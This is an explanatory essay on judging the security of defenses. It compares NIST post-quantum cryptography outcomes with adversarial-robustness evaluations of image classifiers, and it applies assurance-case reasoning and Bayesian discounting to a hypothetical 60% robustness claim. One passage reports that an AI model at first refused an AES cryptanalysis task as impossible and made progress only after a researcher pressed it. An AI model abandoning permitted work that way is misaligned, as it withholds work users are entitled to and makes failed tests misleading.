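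Selected systems may also attract more attacks. Bernstein points out that if researchers broke six more of the 20 systems that NIST rejected, and none of the selected ones, the failure rate for all 48 would rise to 37.5%, slightly above the 35.7% for NIST's selections. NIST's apparent failure of judgment would then be due to a lack of attention to the systems it rejected. However, several rejected systems closely resemble selected ones and are open to the same attacks, which is some evidence against this explanation.

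Bernstein was not a neutral observer, since he co-designed SPHINCS+, one of the systems NIST selected, and helped find attacks on four of the 33 broken systems. He has also accused NIST of making false claims about its process. His count is still fairly easy to check because he names every broken system and the attack that broke it. His rule for unclear cases also keeps the total down.

NIST said, in a passage Bernstein quotes, that security was the most important factor in choosing designs. It said it also considered the designers' security arguments, chose a few partly for "uniqueness and elegance", and wanted to keep a diverse set while reducing the number of designs. Bernstein objects that NIST, which says it works transparently, never explained how much weight it gave each factor.

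The wish for diversity could explain some of the failures, because an organizer who wants at least one type of system to survive may keep several risky types, knowing that some will fail. None of the first four systems NIST chose for standardization (Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+) is among the 33. But any process that drops broken systems will look perfect at first, so it will take years to learn how good the final selection was.

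### SIKE

SIKE was an encryption system with unusually small keys. It relied on SIDH, a method from 2011 that a 2021 paper described as "a decade unscathed". Schwabe notes that competent people had tried to break it, and that two of them had published a paper called *How to not break SIDH*. The designers had even reduced SIKE's parameters during the competition, after a 2019 analysis of the resources needed for the known attacks.

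In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study. A few weeks later, Castryck and Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core, and another team independently found a fast attack. In SIDH, the key exchange SIKE is built on, each side sends extra information about its secret so that both can compute the same key. The attackers used this information to recover the secret. Researchers later broke SIKE's largest version in 11 seconds.

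Schwabe calls this a full break "without any 'warning'", although some cryptographers had publicly raised concerns about SIDH. A larger safety margin would hardly have helped, because the margin was calculated from the cost of older attacks, and the new attack was so much faster that no practical key size would have restored security. Assessors should keep this in mind when a defense's measured accuracy settles after years of small improvements in the attacks, since SIKE's security estimates had looked settled too.

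### How much margin is enough

Some cryptographers think established systems have more margin than they need. In *Too Much Crypto* (2019), Jean-Philippe Aumasson, another co-designer of SPHINCS+, reviewed decades of attacks on standard ciphers and hash functions. He argued that many would be just as safe with far fewer rounds, and proposed 8 rounds instead of 20 for ChaCha, a cipher that protects much internet traffic.

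That argument is compatible with a 48% failure rate because the two concern different kinds of system. Aumasson wrote about symmetric ciphers and hash functions that had survived many years of attack, where researchers can count how many rounds each new attack reaches. Most of the NIST submissions were new public-key systems, whose security depends on mathematical structure that an attacker might exploit all at once. Extra rounds protect against gradual progress, and Aumasson argues that such progress has become very slow against the ciphers he studied, but little of this helps to judge a new design.

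For some newer systems, experts disagree about how large the margin is. The documentation for Kyber-512, the smallest version of Kyber, estimated that an attack would take 2¹⁵¹ operations, which is 2⁸ times the required 2¹⁴³, but said the estimate could be off by a factor of up to 2¹⁶ in either direction. Bernstein cites a later improvement that lowers the estimate by almost ten bits, which would eliminate the margin. NIST, however, adds 20 to 40 bits to account for memory use. Because the size of the margin is unclear, Bernstein's own rule puts Kyber among the unbroken systems.

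### Cryptanalysis by AI systems

Much of the trust in an unbroken system comes from the number of experts who have failed to break it, and in 2026 AI systems began to find attacks that experts had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST competition for signatures, and an improved attack on weakened AES.

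According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years before Mythos found an attack on it in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher supervising the model did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* adds that the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version set as a challenge, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

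Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that the attack roughly halved HAWK's security level and that HAWK's developer withdrew it from the competition. Doubling the key size would have repaired HAWK but made it less efficient than its competitors. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look capable, but the recovered key and the withdrawal are good evidence that the attack works.

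AES held up much better. The model made the best known attack on seven of its ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster, a loss of about 8 to 10 bits of security, but the attack remains impractical. The model at first refused the task on the grounds that further improvement was impossible, and it made progress only after a researcher pressed it for new ideas. If the researcher had accepted the refusal, the test would have been recorded as a failed attack on AES. An assessor who hears that an AI agent failed to break a defense should therefore ask how long the agent kept trying and what instructions it had.

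On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four more papers, all on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points behind several post-quantum standards. Kyber and Dilithium, now standardized as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. For lattices with a fixed number of components, its running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks, roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each component.

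An attack whose operation count grows more slowly can still be useless at the sizes people use. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) operations, where n is the component size, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack needs 2¹²⁸ operations and the new one 2¹²⁸⁰. The new attack is far faster at n = 65,536, but nobody uses components that large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components.

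A panel of 21 independent cryptographers reviewed Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The panel says in its statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest standard versions. Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

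The result still changed how much people trust these systems. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, which the other three papers supported. The review group advised users to keep adopting the standards, but to choose the highest security level they can support and make systems easy to replace. Twelve of the 28 systems NIST selected for round 2 used lattices, so one much better attack could break many of them at once.

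### Cryptography and machine learning compared

The two fields differ most in how far a surviving system is from failure.

| | Cryptography | Machine-learning defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Three of ten rounds for AES-128, but disputed for Kyber-512 | Usually none: the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of images at the stated budget |
| Attackers | Competitions direct many experts to a few dozen systems | Outsiders never attack most defenses |
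| Claim | The work needed for an attack | The share of inputs with no adversarial example within the budget |
| Typical break | New systems often fail completely, while AES has lost little | New defenses often fall to the baseline, while adversarial training has lost a few points |
| Repair by raising a parameter | Possible for HAWK at a price, impossible for SIKE | Larger networks and more data help, but slowly |

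Machine learning has no equivalent of a security level in bits because its claims are of a different kind, as the row on claims shows. A correct key always exists, and anyone with unlimited time can find it, so a cipher's designers claim only that the search would take too long. A claim of 60% robust accuracy means that for 60% of inputs no adversarial example exists, so one that took a year of computation to find would count against the claim as much as one found in a second. Designers of defenses could make a separate claim about how much effort an attack takes, as the effort curves for language-model safeguards do, but the successful attacks on most broken image classifiers took little effort.

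Cryptographic claims make it easier to decide what counts as a break. If a system is claimed to have 128 bits of security, an attack that takes 2⁹⁷ operations counts as a break, even though nobody could perform that many. Users therefore learn of a weakness long before a criminal can exploit it. By contrast, the first successful attack on a machine-learning defense is usually one that criminals could use the same day.

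Defenders in cryptography also have a large computational advantage over attackers. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key but barely slows down the legitimate user. Adversarial training gives defenders no such advantage, because it takes several times as much compute as ordinary training, while an attacker can double the number of search steps with very little compute. Even the best image classifiers trained this way fail far more often than users of a cipher would accept.

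Cryptography and machine learning may differ less in their number of attackers than people assume. As a rough guide to participation in NIST's competition, Schwabe counted messages on its mailing list and found 369 sender addresses, but 15 people sent more than half of the messages. The four re-attack studies on machine-learning defenses have an author in common. A small group of specialists does much of the work in both fields. But NIST gave cryptanalysts a short list of targets and several years to attack them, whereas machine-learning researchers keep publishing new defenses faster than outsiders can test them.

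The failure rates were measured differently, so they don't show which field has better designers. In the 2018 study, one team attacked all nine defenses and broke seven. Bernstein's 33 out of 69 covers every submission, including some that cryptanalysts may have barely examined. Still, a 25% failure rate after a full round of expert review suggests that a machine-learning defense that has survived one re-attack study needs more testing before anyone treats its robustness as established.

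### What machine learning can borrow

Most of cryptography's norms about openness apply directly to machine learning defenses. Designers of a defense can publish the code and trained model and set in advance the accuracy below which they will call the defense broken. Conference organizers could copy the narrowing rounds of a cryptographic competition by choosing a few promising defenses each year and asking several teams to attack them. This would help an assessor more than a prize that few people try to win.

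The practice of attacking weakened versions applies only partly to machine learning defenses. The 2019 checklist asks designers to attack simplified versions of a defense, which can show whether an attack works at all but doesn't give a margin like the three unbroken rounds of AES. AES rounds are similar, so breaking seven gives some idea of how hard it would be to break eight. A defense's components often do different jobs, and an attacker stopped by a filter may be able to bypass it with a different loss function. Designers could get something closer to a margin by testing at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and claiming robustness only at 4/255, though an attack that follows bad gradients might fail at both.

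The review group also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Machine-learning researchers could adopt this practice immediately, and it would fill one of the largest gaps in their record by documenting failed attacks.

Cryptography's practice of combining systems into hybrids is harder to copy when defending a classifier. The review group encourages users to combine systems that rely on different mathematics, and in a properly built hybrid an attacker has to break both to read a message. The two systems have separate keys, so progress against one doesn't help with the other. But two defenses on the same classifier depend on the same image, so an attacker can search for a single change to it that defeats both. Some added defenses have left the model weaker than before.

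Cryptographers also have alternatives to fall back on, so they can recommend a system that may need to be replaced. SPHINCS+, for example, relies on hash functions, so it would survive a break of structured lattices. By contrast, nearly all of the best-tested robust image classifiers use some form of adversarial training. If someone found a much better attack on that method, an assessor would have no comparably tested alternative to recommend.

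## Robustness doubts in an assurance argument

An assessor who has neither a proof nor a long record of outside attacks can still ask which specific doubts about a defense the evidence has removed. Eliminative argumentation is a way of building an assurance case around that question. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) laid its foundations in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, using Francis Bacon's idea, published in 1620, that we gain confidence in a claim by looking for reasons it might be false and ruling them out one at a time.

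On this view, a passed test adds confidence only once we know which doubt it removes. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to remove the doubt that a system fails too often, another 15,000 add no confidence. Similarly, a fourth variant of PGD adds none if it would fail for the same reasons as the first three.

### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues sort defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. Their example in *Eliminative Induction* (2013) is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

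| Defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | A robustness claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | Somebody has enough adversarial examples to push accuracy below the claimed figure |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | A sign of gradient masking suggests that the attack was not working |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is too young to fly | Earlier defenses also survived their designers' attacks, and outsiders then broke them |

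If a rebutting defeater is true, the claim is false. If either of the other two is true, the claim may still be true, but the argument no longer gives us a good reason to believe it.

### An argument for 60% accuracy

Suppose a team puts a filter in front of an adversarially trained classifier and claims that the combination keeps at least 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Under the team's attacks, the combination still classifies 6,400 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Goodenough and colleagues would lay out the argument as a confidence map, which shows each doubt beside the claim, evidence or step it concerns.

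| Part of the map | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 1.0 labels at least 6,000 of the 10,000 test images correctly under every change of up to 8/255 |
| Rebutting defeater | Unless a known attack leaves fewer than 6,000 correct |
| Evidence | Results showing that properly working attacks leave 6,400 correct |
| Undermining defeater | But the gradient attacks got stuck |
| Inference rule | If properly working attacks leave at least 6,000 correct, every allowed attack does |
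| Undercutting defeater | Unless a better attack exists, as it did for most earlier defenses |

The claim covers one version of the model and one set of images. Extending it to the photographs the classifier receives in use would require another step in the argument, which is open to doubt because those photographs may not resemble the test set.

One new adversarial example would not rebut this claim, because the claim allows 4,000 errors and the team's attacks have caused only 3,600. An outsider would need adversarial examples for at least 401 of the images that survived those attacks. The team could then check whether each altered image stays within the budget.

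Now suppose that the gradient-free Square Attack succeeds on 150 images that survived every gradient attack. The classifier still gets 6,250 right, so the claim still holds. But the gradient attacks missed examples they should have found, so the team can no longer present them as working properly. The team finds that the filter was blocking the gradient, attacks again using a smooth approximation of the filter, and gets the count down to 6,180. No other attack in its collection lowers the count further. The evidence is usable again, but the margin has shrunk from 400 images to 180.

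The inference rule can fail even if the attack results are sound. A tailored attack lowered MeanSparse's AutoAttack score by 2.2 percentage points. The same drop would lower this team's classifier from 61.8% to 59.6% and make the team's claim false.

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) examines a very similar inference about ordinary software. A static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, finds no errors, and the developers conclude that the system is reliable. Even if the tool found everything it can detect, the system might still fail because of a timing error or a mistaken requirement. Goodenough therefore treats a clean result as weak evidence of reliability. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness for the same reason.

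The general doubts in the map break down into more specific ones, and for each we can say what evidence would remove it.

| Specific doubt | Type | Evidence that would remove it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacks got stuck | Undermining | Different losses and a gradient-free attack give similar results, and the attack finds planted examples | Removed after the repair |
| The program miscounted its successes | Undermining | A separate program recounts them from the saved images | Removed |
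| The team tested a different version | Undermining | The tested and deployed files have the same digital fingerprint | Removed |
| The attacks pursued the wrong goal | Undercutting | Outsiders attack the complete defense and its final label | Removed |
| The team picked the version on which its attacks happened to do badly | Undercutting | The score holds under attacks that played no part in the choice | Removed |
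| An attack that nobody has tried would succeed | Undercutting | Certificates for at least 6,000 of the images | Remains |

Calling a doubt "removed" is a judgment. Goodenough and colleagues stop refining a doubt when reviewers find nothing credible left to question, but reviewers can stop too soon. Two flawed evaluations passed even the planted-example test.

The last doubt remains because the best certified accuracy at this budget is about 40%, so no team can yet supply the 6,000 certificates. More outside attacks would make an undiscovered attack less likely but would not rule it out.

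Goodenough and colleagues say that developers who cannot remove a doubt must fix the system or change the claim. If a device sometimes fails in the cold, its makers can tell users not to operate it below freezing. The team here could likewise claim only that two outside groups, working for 200 hours each, failed to push accuracy below 60%. The evidence would fully support that claim, but anyone relying on it must explain why resistance to 200 hours of work is enough.

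### Turning known attacks into a list of doubts

An assessor can turn each way researchers have broken a defense into a question about the next one, and so doesn't have to think of every doubt from scratch.

| Known attack technique | Doubt about a new defense | The assessor can strike it out if |
|---|---|---|
| Longer search | The original search stopped early | Doubling the steps and adding restarts changes little |
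| A different loss | The loss flattens out or points the wrong way | Several unlike losses agree |
| Approximate gradients | Some component blocks the gradient | The attack gets around that component, or the defense has none |
| Averaged gradients | Randomness misleads the attack | More random draws change nothing, or the defense is deterministic |
| Joint attack | The attack fools the classifier but alerts a detector | The attack targets both, or the defense has no detector |
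| A new objective | The defense translates the "wrong" answer back into the right one | The attack aims at the label that the user sees |

Such a list is quick to use, and every item has a fairly definite answer, but it contains only techniques somebody has already thought of. If an assessor had based the list on AutoAttack's four attacks, the dummy-class defense could have passed every item, even though an attack with the right objective roughly halved the score of one version. The attack that broke SIKE was not on the cryptographers' list either.

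Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters is complete. They write the general form of an argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where the dots stand for exceptions that nobody has identified. In an example about the keypad of a medical device, they add a separate doubt that the designers may have overlooked some kind of keypad error. A robustness argument needs the same kind of doubt, worded as "unless the list of attacks omits one that would work".

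Showing that a defense withstands more of the known attacks does little to remove doubt about unknown ones. The more relevant evidence is how often defenses that had passed every known test were later broken, along with any independent reason to expect this defense to work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) warn in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that such reasons may be impossible to find for existing machine-learning systems, because these systems lack the kind of design that would supply them. Adversarial training is a partial exception, since its training goal matches the property the team claims. That match explains why the classifier should resist small input changes at all, but not why it should score 60% rather than 55%.

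### The Baconian score

Goodenough and colleagues summarize an argument with a Baconian score of i|n, read as "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts reviewers have identified about the claim and i is the number they have removed. When a map breaks a general doubt into specific ones, only the specific ones count. The team's argument therefore scores 5|6.

The score counts how many of the known doubts about a claim have been removed, and it is not a probability. A claim that scores 0|6 may well be true even though nobody has removed any of the six doubts, and a score of 6|6 doesn't make a claim certain. The score also can't be simplified like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two known doubts and 1|2 leaves one.

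The score also depends on how the developers divide up the argument. In an example from 2012, a program consists of four blocks of code, and one successful test runs through three of them. If the developers argue block by block, they have removed three of four doubts and score 3|4. If they argue by paths, the same test scores only 1|2, because there are two possible paths through the program and the test followed one of them.

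The same thing happens if we divide the doubts about the 60% claim differently.

| How the team divides the doubts | Score | Misread as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 5\|6 | 83% |
| "The attacks got stuck" becomes five doubts, about steps, step size, restarts, loss and gradients | 9\|10 | 90% |
| "An untried attack would succeed" becomes five doubts, each about a different kind of attack | 5\|10 | 50% |

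Nobody has run a new test in any of these rows. A team that wanted to look good could split the doubts it had already answered into as many parts as possible and leave the hard one undivided.

Goodenough and colleagues reply that scores from differently structured arguments should never be compared, and that the total number of doubts is "not so interesting". They care about the doubts that remain, which explain why confidence is incomplete and help people decide where to do more work. This is a good reason to keep the list of doubts, but a weaker reason to keep the score. In the last row of the table, even the number of remaining doubts rises from one to five. They also acknowledged in 2012 that some doubts are more likely or more important than others, which a count ignores.

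One useful feature of the counting rule for robustness evidence is that a doubt shared by two parts of an argument counts only once. Suppose a team has removed two of the three doubts facing each of two attack results. If all six doubts are different, the combined score is 4|6. If the second attack nearly copies the first and faces the same three doubts, the score is still 2|3.

Goodenough and colleagues also argue that the score conveys the value of a test better than a probability does. If each of the four blocks of code has a 0.1% chance of containing an error, the program has a 99.6% chance of being error-free before testing. The successful test raises this only to 99.9%, while the score goes from 0|4 to 3|4. But the argument depends on the program being almost certainly sound to begin with. The starting probability is one of the most important facts about a new defense without a proof,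 because most such defenses have turned out to be breakable, and the score omits it. The team's 5|6 would be the same whether outsiders usually broke 1 or 80 of every 100 such defenses.

### Assurance 2.0

Someone using eliminative argumentation tries to refute the statement that the classifier falls below 60%. In Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020, developers begin with positive reasons why the classifier should stay above 60%. They then use defeaters to test the argument and record any doubts they cannot resolve.

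*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) classes every claim in an assurance argument as true, false or unsupported. When somebody attaches a doubt to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it become unsupported. The case stays open until the developers have dealt with the doubt.

This distinction suits attack results well. If the gradient attacks turn out to have been stuck, the 60% claim becomes unsupported but not false, because a bad test doesn't show that the classifier is weak. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that concluding a claim is false because its support failed is a fallacy, called denying the antecedent. A verified set of 4,001 errors, however, would show that the claim is false.

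Developers can deal with a doubt by refuting it, changing the argument or the system, or accepting it as a residual risk. A refuted doubt has no further effect on the case, although the developers can keep it as a comment for later readers. In a Baconian score, by contrast, removing a doubt counts in the claim's favor. Diemert and colleagues describe an open disagreement about whether resolving a doubt should earn extra credit or only restore the argument to its earlier state. For robustness claims, credit seems reasonable if the doubt was credible and the test could have confirmed it, but a team should get none for inventing a far-fetched doubt and dismissing it.

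Assurance 2.0 also has a demanding stopping rule. The justification must be indefeasible, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. Stated without qualification, the 60% claim cannot meet this standard, because someone could credibly find a better attack.

The team could still accept the residual risk of an undiscovered attack if it showed that this risk, meaning the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its severity, was small enough. Because published defenses are routinely broken, it is hard to argue that a failure is unlikely, so the team would have to argue that a failure would do little harm. The risk is probably acceptable if a wrong label puts a holiday photograph in the wrong album, but if a wrong label unlocks a door, the team needs another safeguard or a different claim.

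### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, five of whom described a stricter kind of review than the rest. These five took each step of the argument separately and asked whether the evidence or subclaims supported the conclusion. Such a review is the most likely to catch an unsupported step from "no attack found" to "robust".

Those who used defeaters generally found them valuable but had some difficulties. They had no clear rule for when to stop looking for doubts. They were unsure whether to leave resolved doubts in the finished case, where readers unfamiliar with the method might mistake them for faults. They could also often reword a doubt as a positive claim or a positive claim as a doubt, so a case could accumulate many resolved defeaters that had never been serious doubts.

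Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of numerical methods, one had a positive opinion, and only two had used such a method on a real system. Some thought that a number without a sound basis was worse than no number, because managers and regulators might trust it. Others did not know how they would defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator who asked where it came from.

Seventeen of the practitioners said that some kind of confidence assessment had helped on past projects, but only six said they had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system. Fourteen had used them to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system.

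These findings describe what practitioners do, not whether those practices work, and they come mostly from safety engineering. Sixteen of the practitioners had worked on cases mainly about safety and four on cases mainly about security, so few had needed to account for an opponent who studies the system and adapts to it.

### When to reopen the argument

A robustness argument can become outdated even if nobody changes the classifier. Goodenough lists several ways developers can respond to evidence against a claim. They can fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the new evidence is mistaken, or accept it and have less confidence in the claim. They can also restore a doubt they previously removed. The team should review the 60% claim after any of the following events.

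| Event | Effect on the argument | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack leaves 5,900 images correct | It rebuts the claim if the altered images are within the budget | Check the saved images, then lower the claim or change the defense |
| A new attack leaves 6,050 correct | The claim survives, but the earlier attacks missed at least 130 examples | Restore the doubt that they got stuck, and search again |
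| Outsiders break a defense with a similar filter | The same method might work here | Adapt the attack to this filter and run it |
| The team retrains the model or changes how it prepares images | The results belong to an older version | Repeat the attacks on the new version |

Goodenough also allows developers to leave the argument unchanged if the new evidence fits a doubt they had already listed as unresolved. That would be a poor excuse here, because the team listed "an untried attack would succeed" from the start and could say it had allowed for almost any later break. Once an attack has pushed the count below 6,000, the claim is false, even though the team had admitted this could happen.

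Two defenses are similar for this purpose if they share a component or if attacks on them failed for the same reason. A different filter that also blocks gradients is therefore more similar to this defense than another adversarially trained network with no filter. A much better attack on adversarial training itself would require reassessing this argument and every other one that relies on an adversarially trained network.

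Small changes to the model also count, because compressing the weights to fit on a phone, or replacing the code that resizes images, could lower the result by more than the 180-image margin. Six of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed said that one reason to prepare an assurance case was to have a record they could update as the system changed. A team making a robustness claim also has to follow new attacks, so it should name someone to watch for them and set a deadline for testing each relevant one on the deployed version.

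## Putting numbers on the discount

The team that put a filter in front of an adversarially trained classifier has removed five of the six doubts about its result, but that doesn't show how likely the sixth is to matter. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the 60% claim needs at least a rough probability that a better attack exists.

### Updating on survival

Let π be the probability, before a new evaluation, that a defense is as robust as its designers claim. The miss rate β is the probability that the evaluation finds no break although the defense is breakable. Imagine 1,000 defenses with π = 10% and β = 0.4. All 100 robust defenses survive, and so do 360 of the 900 breakable ones. Of the 460 survivors, 100 are robust, or 22%. In general,

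confidence after survival = π / (π + (1 − π)β)

| Miss rate β | Robust survivors | Breakable survivors | Confidence after survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 360 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 53% |

These miss rates are only illustrations. To raise confidence that a defense is robust from 10% to 95%, an evaluation would have to catch more than 99.4% of breakable defenses.

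People often overlook the starting probability. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a well-known puzzle about a disease that affects 1% of people. A test catches every case but gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, but people asked to estimate that chance say 85% on average. The arithmetic is the same for a defense with π = 1% and β = 0.1.

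The formula assumes that a robust defense always survives. A faulty attack can appear to break one, for example by exceeding its perturbation budget, but checking the saved images should catch most such errors.

An assessor must also avoid counting the same test twice. Published defenses have nearly always passed their designers' own tests, so a starting probability taken from the published record already accounts for that success. Judging by the ICLR 2018 record, a new defense has a 20% to 33% chance of holding up. If it then survives a new evaluation with β = 0.4, the chance rises to between 38% and 56%. Even these figures may be too high, because a defense counted as holding up in 2018 if one team failed to break it.

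An assessor can't estimate β for designers' own tests from the published record, because most defenses that fail those tests are never published. For a standard suite or an AI agent, an assessor can run the tool on defenses already known to be broken and count the misses. The estimate will probably be too low if the tool's makers had those breaks in mind when they built it.

### Evaluations with the same blind spot

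If two evaluations each have a miss rate of 0.4, it is tempting to multiply and get 0.16. That is correct only if a miss by the first makes a miss by the second no more likely. The proper calculation is

β for both = β₁ × (probability that the second misses a breakable defense that the first missed)

Suppose that 30% of breakable defenses translate a "wrong" answer back into the right one, as the dummy-class defense does, and that every evaluation misses all of them because it optimizes the wrong objective. Each evaluation also misses one in seven of the other breakable defenses, independently of the other evaluations. The miss rate of a single evaluation is still 0.4, but repeating the evaluation helps much less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

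| Evaluations survived | Confidence if we multiply miss rates | Confidence with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 41% | 26% |
| 5 | 92% | 27% |

With the shared blind spot, even a thousand evaluations would leave confidence at 27%. Bloomfield and Rushby give a general rule for the value of a second piece of evidence. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two results, then

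P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A robust defense always survives, so the numerator of the right-hand fraction is 1, and the second survival adds more evidence the less likely it was after the first. In this example, a defense that has survived one evaluation has an 83% chance of surviving another with the same blind spot, compared with 53% for one whose misses are independent.

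### What small samples allow

Suppose outsiders attack 12 defenses of some kind and break them all. If the survival rate were p, the chance of no survivors would be (1 − p)¹². That falls to 5% when p is about 22%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the survival rate is below about 22%. One survivor among the 12 would raise the limit to 34%.

It would take 59 breaks in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of defenses survive, and 299 to show that fewer than 1% do. No re-attack study comes near either number.

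The 22% limit also requires the 12 defenses to be a fair sample. If the attackers chose them because they looked weak, no formula based on the 12 results can correct for that.

Uncertainty about the starting probability carries over into the final estimate. In the 2018 study, two of nine claims held, which gives a 95% interval for the survival rate of about 3% to 60%. If a defense then survives one more evaluation with β = 0.4, the range becomes 7% to 79%. An assessor who reports only the middle of such a range hides most of the uncertainty.

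### Choosing a reference class

The assessor also has to decide which earlier defenses to compare with the new one, because the filter in front of the adversarially trained classifier belongs to several groups of defenses.

| Reference class | Record | 95% upper limit on survival | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified white-box defenses at ICLR 2018 | 2 of 9 claims held | 55% | Most have little in common with this filter |
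| The thirteen defenses re-attacked in 2020 | 0 of 13 held | 21% | The attackers wanted instructive examples |
| Additions to adversarially trained models, described earlier | 0 of 3 kept their gain | 63% | Two of the three use the same method |

The third group resembles the filter most closely but has too few members to support a firm rate. A common compromise is to start with a broad group at reduced weight and then add the close matches. If each of the nine ICLR defenses counts as a third of a case, they contribute two-thirds of a survivor in three cases. Adding the three close matches, all of which failed, gives two-thirds of a survivor in six cases, or 11%. The one-third weight is a judgment, and counting the ICLR defenses at full weight would raise the rate to two in 12, or 17%.

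Assessors should choose the reference class before they look at its survival rate. Otherwise they can keep trying classes until one gives the answer they want. They can also show the result for two or three reasonable classes, and if all of them lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter which class they choose.

### Discounting the accuracy itself

A defense with a claimed accuracy of 60% is technically broken if its accuracy drops to 58%, but it may still be useful. It therefore helps to estimate how far the accuracy might fall, as well as whether the claim is true.

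For a deterministic classifier tested only by its designers, the AutoAttack comparison of 46 models is a reasonable guide. The median drop in that comparison would lower a reported robust accuracy of 60% to about 56%. About three-quarters of the drops would leave at least 50.8%, and the rest would leave between 48.5% and zero. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore probably 51% to 60%, with about a one-in-four chance that it is much lower.

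Subtracting the median drop of 3.9 points works badly when the reported accuracy is low, because 3.9 points is a small part of 60% but a quarter of 15.5%. In those cases, the assessor can instead multiply the reported accuracy by the share that earlier defenses kept.

If the designers have already run AutoAttack, the assessor should instead use the gaps between AutoAttack results and those of later tailored attacks. For the three additions in the table above, those gaps were 2.2, 3.2 and 7.1 points. Subtracting each from the filter team's 61.8% leaves 59.6%, 58.6% or 54.7%, all below the claimed 60%.

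Three gaps are weak evidence about the worst case. Even if the new filter came from the same population as those three defenses, its gap would have a one-in-four chance of being larger than any of theirs. On the other hand, the team has already attacked through a smooth approximation of the filter, the kind of attack that exposed MeanSparse, so the 61.8% may already include much of the discount. A range of 54% to 62% is defensible, but the team has no good basis for promising 60%.

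### Measuring the weight of evidence

A high final probability can come from a strong test or from a high starting probability. Confirmation measures try to isolate what the evidence contributed. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including these:

Eells = P(C | E) − P(C)

Keynes = log( P(C | E) / P(C) )

Good = log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) )

Kemeny–Oppenheim = ( P(E | C) − P(E | not C) ) / ( P(E | C) + P(E | not C) )

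Good's measure dates from his codebreaking work with Alan Turing in the Second World War. When E is "the defense survived", P(E | C) is 1 and P(E | not C) is β, so Good's measure is log(1/β) and the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is (1 − β)/(1 + β). The table gives the results for β = 0.1 and two starting probabilities, using base-10 logarithms.

| | Start at 10% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after survival | 53% | 99% |
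| Eells | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Keynes | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Good | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Given β, the last two measures don't need a starting probability, so assessors who start with different probabilities can agree that a test was strong and still differ about whether the defense is robust. If an off-the-shelf attack would fail against the filter whether or not the defense was robust, β is 1 and all four measures are zero.

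None of the measures includes a threshold for how much evidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into them and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The updating formula needs exact values for π and β, and an assessor may not be able to defend either. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from "the inevitability of uncertainty" and argues for treating confidence formally. Researchers have since developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they have strong evidence for. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that many complete sets of beliefs will fit such a partial statement.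 The method updates all of them on the test results and gives the least favorable answer.

Suppose an assessor will say only that the defense has a 10% chance of being robust. If it is breakable, each outside team has the same unknown probability β of missing the break, independently of the others. After k teams have failed,

chance of surviving one more team = (π + (1 − π)βᵏ⁺¹) / (π + (1 − π)βᵏ)

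The assessor looks for the β that makes the answer as low as possible.

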